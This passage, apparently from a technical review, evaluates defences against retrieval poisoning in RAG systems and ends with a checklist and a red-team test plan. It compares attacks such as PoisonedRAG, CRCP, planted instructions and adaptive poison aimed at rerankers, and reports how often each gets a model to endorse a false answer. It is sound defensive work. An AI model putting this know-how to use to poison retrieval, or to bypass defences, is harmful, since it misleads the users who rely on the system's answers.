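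String matching also distorted these counts. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had changed the result. They found that 16 of the 20 preventions were genuine, but only six of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. The rise from 17 to 29 on the clean collection may have a similar cause, because TrustRAG's answers to a separate set of clean queries had a median length of about 170 words, and a long answer has more chances to mention a wrong name.

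They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the target. The table gives results out of 100 with one planted passage per question, and the judge's uncertain cases are in brackets:

| Question set and defence | Contains the target | Endorses the target |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 60 | 35 (9) |
| HotpotQA, RobustRAG keywords | 60 | 34 (13) |
| HotpotQA, prompt urging caution | 72 | 61 (10) |
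| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 (10) |
| NQ, none | 64 | 42 (11) |
| NQ, RobustRAG keywords | 42 | 20 (13) |
| NQ, prompt urging caution | 70 | 55 (13) |
| NQ, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 (11) |

On NQ, the keyword method beats TrustRAG when scored by string matching but clearly loses when scored by endorsement. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG looks useless by string matching but is the best of the three by endorsement. Even if TrustRAG had endorsed the target in all of its uncertain answers and the keyword method in none, TrustRAG would still be ahead, 21 to 34 on HotpotQA and 18 to 20 on NQ. The simple prompt made results worse under either rule.

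The judge was much less useful for measuring accuracy on clean queries. On 200 clean HotpotQA queries, it left the correctness of TrustRAG's answer undecided in 147 cases, and on NQ in 139. TrustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA could therefore be anywhere from 14.5% to 88%, compared with 43.5% to 83.5% for the undefended system. The judge also agreed with human readers less often about correctness (50 of 68 clear cases) than about endorsement (64 of 69). Dahal and Xiong accept that their experiment doesn't settle how TrustRAG affects accuracy on clean queries.

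They also report that an early version of their code saved only the first line of the keyword method's answers, a mistake that is easy to repeat. With only the first lines saved, the target appeared in 23 of 100 HotpotQA answers with one planted passage and 26 with five. With the full answers, the counts were 60 and 91.

Using the same queries in every condition makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose accuracy is about 60% and the defence changes whether the answer is correct for one query in ten. If each condition uses a separate sample of 100 queries, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. It falls to about six points if both conditions use the same 100 queries, and to about two if they share 1,000. Many of the experiments on these defences used 100 or 200 queries, so they could easily miss a drop of three or four points in clean accuracy.

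### A checklist for a fair test

1. Draw about 1,000 queries from real traffic, including questions that need several documents, and run all of them in all four conditions.
2. Choose thresholds on a different set of queries, then use identical settings for the clean and poisoned runs.
3. Compare the defended system with the same retriever undefended, even if a change of retriever is planned anyway.
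4. Record SR and answer accuracy. For questions that need several documents, also record whether all of them arrived.
5. Count refusals and empty prompts separately, and treat a refusal as a wrong answer when calculating clean accuracy.
6. Save complete answers. Judge whether each one endorses the attacker's answer, read the cases that changed, and give a range if many remain uncertain.
7. Report target answers prevented and introduced as two numbers, next to the change on clean queries.
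8. When comparing two defences, adjust them to the same clean cost first, then see which one stops more attacks.
9. Give the number of queries behind every rate, and say what any ± value means.
10. Put the measured losses into the break-even formula with a low and a high guess for both the attack rate and the harm. If the decision changes between the guesses, better estimates of those two numbers are worth more than further tuning.

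## Testing the defence in a full pipeline and against attackers who adapt

Many deployed systems already divide documents into chunks and rerank the results, and both steps stop some poisoning attacks as a side effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested neither RAGPart nor RAGMask on such a pipeline, so chunking and reranking might have stopped some of the attacks that the defences stopped in their tests.

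### What chunking and reranking already stop

Nie and colleagues ran four attacks on a system with only a retriever and a language model, then on one that also chunked the documents and reranked the results. With GPT-4o, adding the two steps changed answer attack success and clean accuracy as follows:

| | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% → 13% | 88% → 17% | 85% → 15% |
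| RAG Paradox | 90% → 15% | 85% → 15% | 89% → 16% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% → 32% | 94% → 35% | 90% → 36% |
| CRCP | 93% → 92% | 93% → 92% | 90% → 89% |
| Accuracy without an attack | 46.2% → 45.1% | 49.9% → 50.2% | 60.0% → 57.9% |

On NQ, the two steps stopped most PoisonedRAG attacks and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. CRCP, which Nie and colleagues designed for the full pipeline, barely lowered it.

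A strong baseline makes an extra defence harder to justify. If a poisoned retrieval is as bad as a missed document, RAGMask on its own breaks even on NQ when attackers target 20% of queries. Suppose a reranker already stops most attacks, so that RAGMask prevents only 10 poisoned retrievals per 100 attacked queries instead of 53, but still causes as many missed documents on clean queries. The break-even share then rises to 57%. If a poisoned retrieval is 100 times worse than a missed document, the break-even share rises from 0.25% to 1.3%.

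The fall from 88% to 13% may be larger than most operators would see. Nie and colleagues measure chunks in characters, and their largest chunk, 512 characters, holds about 85 words. Even at that size, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document kept a median of about 71% of the whole document's similarity to the query. At least half of the poisoned documents must therefore have been too long for one chunk, whereas the original PoisonedRAG texts are short enough to fit. The original texts also answer the question directly, and a reranker is meant to rank such texts highly, so they may survive much better.

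The answer rates also need careful reading because the same answer can count as both correct and the attacker's. In the simple system on NQ, 33% of the answers under PoisonedRAG counted as correct and 88% as the attacker's, so at least a fifth must have counted as both.

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, tested reranking without chunking and found a much smaller benefit. The attack plants one fluent passage of roughly 100 words per query, on the query's own subject. These are the results on a 361,000-passage version of NQ, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim:

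| Pipeline | Poison in the top ten | Attacker's answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Dense retriever and reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| The same, with poison aimed at the reranker | 79.4% | 51.2% |
| Dense retriever, keyword search and reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| The same, with poison aimed at all three | 71.6% | 44.1% |

Larger rerankers cut the share of queries with poison in the top ten to about 68%, but added up to 340 milliseconds per query instead of 120. Qian aimed the adaptive poison only at the small reranker and assumed the attacker had a model from the same family. An attacker who has to guess which reranker is in use might do worse.

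*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026) similarly reports that reranking strongly weakened earlier attacks, but that an attack designed to pass the reranker could still work with a single malicious document. A reranker is therefore a useful baseline, but an operator can't assume it will stop an attacker who expects it.

### Fitting a defence around the existing steps

Adding RAGPart or RAGMask to a full pipeline raises questions that did not arise in the original tests. If RAGPart divides each 512-character chunk into five, each fragment has only about 17 words. Using the chunks as fragments avoids such short fragments, but the vote then selects whole documents, which may not fit in the prompt.

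RAGMask could run before the reranker, but if the reranker then processes the original text, it may respond to the same boost that RAGMask has just discounted. RAGMask would also have to test more passages. At α = 4, supplying the reranker with 50 candidates would require testing 200 passages, or 2,000 masked versions if each passage has ten spans. Running RAGMask after the reranker would require less computation, but the reranker may already have discarded the genuine passages needed as replacements.

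### Early and late chunking

The order of chunking and embedding also matters. Early chunking divides a document into chunks and then embeds each one separately. Late chunking runs the whole document through the retriever to produce a vector for every token, then divides these vectors into chunks and averages each chunk.

Suppose a camping stove listing contains one sentence about quiet kettles. Under early chunking, a chunk with only that sentence has an embedding entirely about kettles. Under late chunking, the sentence's token vectors also reflect the stove text around it, so the chunk's embedding is farther from that of a query about kettles.

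Late chunking weakened CRCP somewhat, which Nie and colleagues attribute to this dilution. With 128-character chunks, the attack's success rate was mostly 80% to 85% of queries under early chunking and 70% to 77% under late chunking. With 512-character chunks, it reached about 90% under both, presumably because each chunk already contained most of its context.

Late chunking could also help an attacker, since a boosted sentence can influence the vectors of surrounding chunks. For the same reason, it fits badly with RAGPart, which relies on embedding each fragment separately.

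### Attackers who know the defence

The argument that poison needs an unusually long embedding to beat RAGPart's average is reasonable if the attacker boosts one fragment. But if most fragments score well, their average is high even if no embedding is unusually long.

With k = 3, RAGPart's robustness condition holds only if fewer than half of the document's fragments are poisoned, whatever N is. Raising N to 15, for example, doesn't help against an attacker who poisons eight fragments.

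A merchant who fills most of a stove listing with text about kettles has little room left to sell the stove. An attacker planting a false claim relevant to the query doesn't have this problem, because the text that matches the query can also contain the claim.

CRCP is the existing attack that comes closest to testing this weakness, because its documents stay relevant to the query when a system splits them. The best 512-character chunk kept a median of 95% of the whole document's similarity to the query. The attack might still fail against RAGPart, which averages several fragments instead of taking the best one. CRCP would also be a good test of RAGMask, because masking one span leaves relevant text in the others. Nie and colleagues tested CRCP against four other defences, but not against RAGPart or RAGMask.

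The evidence that Pathmanathan and colleagues do have includes the longer runs of HotFlip. They increased the number of search iterations from 30 to 100, with Multilingual E5 on NQ, and measured retrieval attack success:

| Iterations | No defence | RAGPart (N = 5, k = 3) | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 0% | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 70 | 82% | 0% | 6% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 2% |

The longer HotFlip runs answer the objection that the original runs were too short to be a fair test. But the poisoned text was still tuned against an undefended retriever, so the attack was stronger but not adaptive. The sample was also small, because some poisoned documents took up to an hour to make.

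AdvRAGgen, the fluent-paraphrase attack, is a harder test, and both defences stopped most of it. But it was trained using similarity scores from Contriever with no defence in place, so an attacker who trained against the defended system might do considerably better.

Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank with poisoned documents designed to evade it. Averaged over three attacks and judged by a language model, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 1.6% on HotpotQA, 3.4% on NQ and 1.9% on MS MARCO. Accuracy under attack fell by about two percentage points on each dataset.

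The numbers are encouraging, but Yin and colleagues don't describe how they made the poison evasive or report how well it worked without a defence. The results would look the same if avoiding ProGRank also made the poison too weak to mislead an undefended system. The test also left out fluent poison text that needs no tuned tokens.

RobustRAG's guarantee is stronger evidence, at least for the questions it covers, because it holds even if the attacker knows the defence. Qian tested a simpler majority vote among answers from separate passages, again with one planted passage per query. The attacker's answer won on 38% of queries with five passages and 31% with ten. Adding keyword search and a reranker lowered these rates to 26% and 21%, but responses took 6 and 11 times as long as usual.

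### How much the attack and collection matter

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 attacks and seven defences on 15 question sets. Seven of the attacks try to produce a particular wrong answer, and on the original NQ collection these succeeded on 51% to 97% of questions. They succeeded on 4% to 50% after the researchers added a moderate number of correct texts, and on 0% to 20% with a large number.

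The ranking of the attacks changed as well. The table gives answer attack success for five of them, with both defences tested on the original collection:

| Attack | Original NQ | Moderately enlarged NQ | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, basic version | 62% | 11% | 31% | 5% |
| Instruction planted in a passage | 94% | 16% | 28% | 3% |
| AGGD, gradient-based | 51% | 4% | 23% | 4% |
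| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 25% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 26% | 4% |

The planted instruction looks slightly more dangerous than CorruptRAG-AK on the original collection, but it succeeds about a third as often on the enlarged one. An operator whose collection states each fact several times may therefore choose the wrong attack by testing only the one with the highest published success rate.

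TrustRAG kept the success rates of all seven attacks at 6% or below here. Yet when Nie and colleagues tested it against CRCP on NQ with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 69% of the time. They attribute this to CRCP needing only one highly ranked passage, which leaves TrustRAG no group of similar texts to find. Across their four defences, four language models and three question sets, CRCP's success rate never fell below 65%. The gap between the two teams' results is large enough to matter, but they used different pipelines, so the difference in attacks may not explain all of it.

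The attack's success also depends on the language model. In the benchmark, the planted instruction worked at least 90% of the time on eight of ten models, but 83% on Llama 4 and 65% on Claude. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator should repeat the test with the model in use.

### Retrievers built on language models

All four retrievers in the RAGPart and RAGMask experiments are encoder-only models, which process a text in both directions at once. Many newer retrievers are adapted from decoder-only models such as Qwen, which generate text. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that these newer retrievers were more resistant to white-box corpus poisoning than encoder-only ones. Poisoned documents made for another retriever were largely ineffective against them. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be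 more robust.

Qian's passages transferred far better. They were made for Contriever but reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of queries on five other retrievers, including two commercial embedding models. The type of attack probably explains much of the difference. A gradient-based attack on the embedding can exploit quirks of one retriever, while a fluent passage about the right subject is likely to match the query in any good retriever. Changing to a newer retriever may therefore reduce the threat from gradient-tuned tokens but do little against false passages that are relevant to the query.

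Li and colleagues also found that replacing words in a query with synonyms still worsened the newer retrievers' performance. Tests should therefore include several wordings of each question, since the defence and the poison may each work for only some wordings.

RAGMask also needs a small change for decoder-only models. They usually have no mask token, so the operator has to delete the span or hide it from the model's attention, and then choose δ again.

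### A test plan

1. **Start with the existing pipeline.** Copy the collection to an isolated system, with the chunk size, retriever, reranker and language model used in production. Measure attack success with chunking alone, with reranking alone and with both, then add the defence. The improvement over the version with both is what the defence contributes. Measure its clean cost on the same pipeline, following the checklist for clean queries.
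2. **Run known attacks of different kinds.** Include gradient-tuned tokens, inserted questions, fluent paraphrases, planted instructions and relevant falsehoods with no boost. Add at least one attack designed for chunking and reranking. Use some poisoned documents that fit inside a chunk and some that don't.
3. **Give the attacker the defence.** The testers should know its settings and judge their attempts by the final answer of the defended system. Record success at several levels of effort, as in the longer HotFlip runs, to see whether it is still rising. Then run the same poison without the defence. If it fails there too, it was too weak to test anything. If it does worse against the defence than a known attack, the testers haven't adapted well enough.
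4. **Plant several documents per query.** Try one, two, three and five, then enough to fill the candidate list. Use near-copies in one run and independently written texts in another, because clustering defences handle them differently. For RAGPart, also put the poison in different fragments of different documents.
5. **Report the worst result as well as the average.** An attacker will use whichever method works best. Give the number of queries too: if no attack succeeds in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 attempts the limit is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%.
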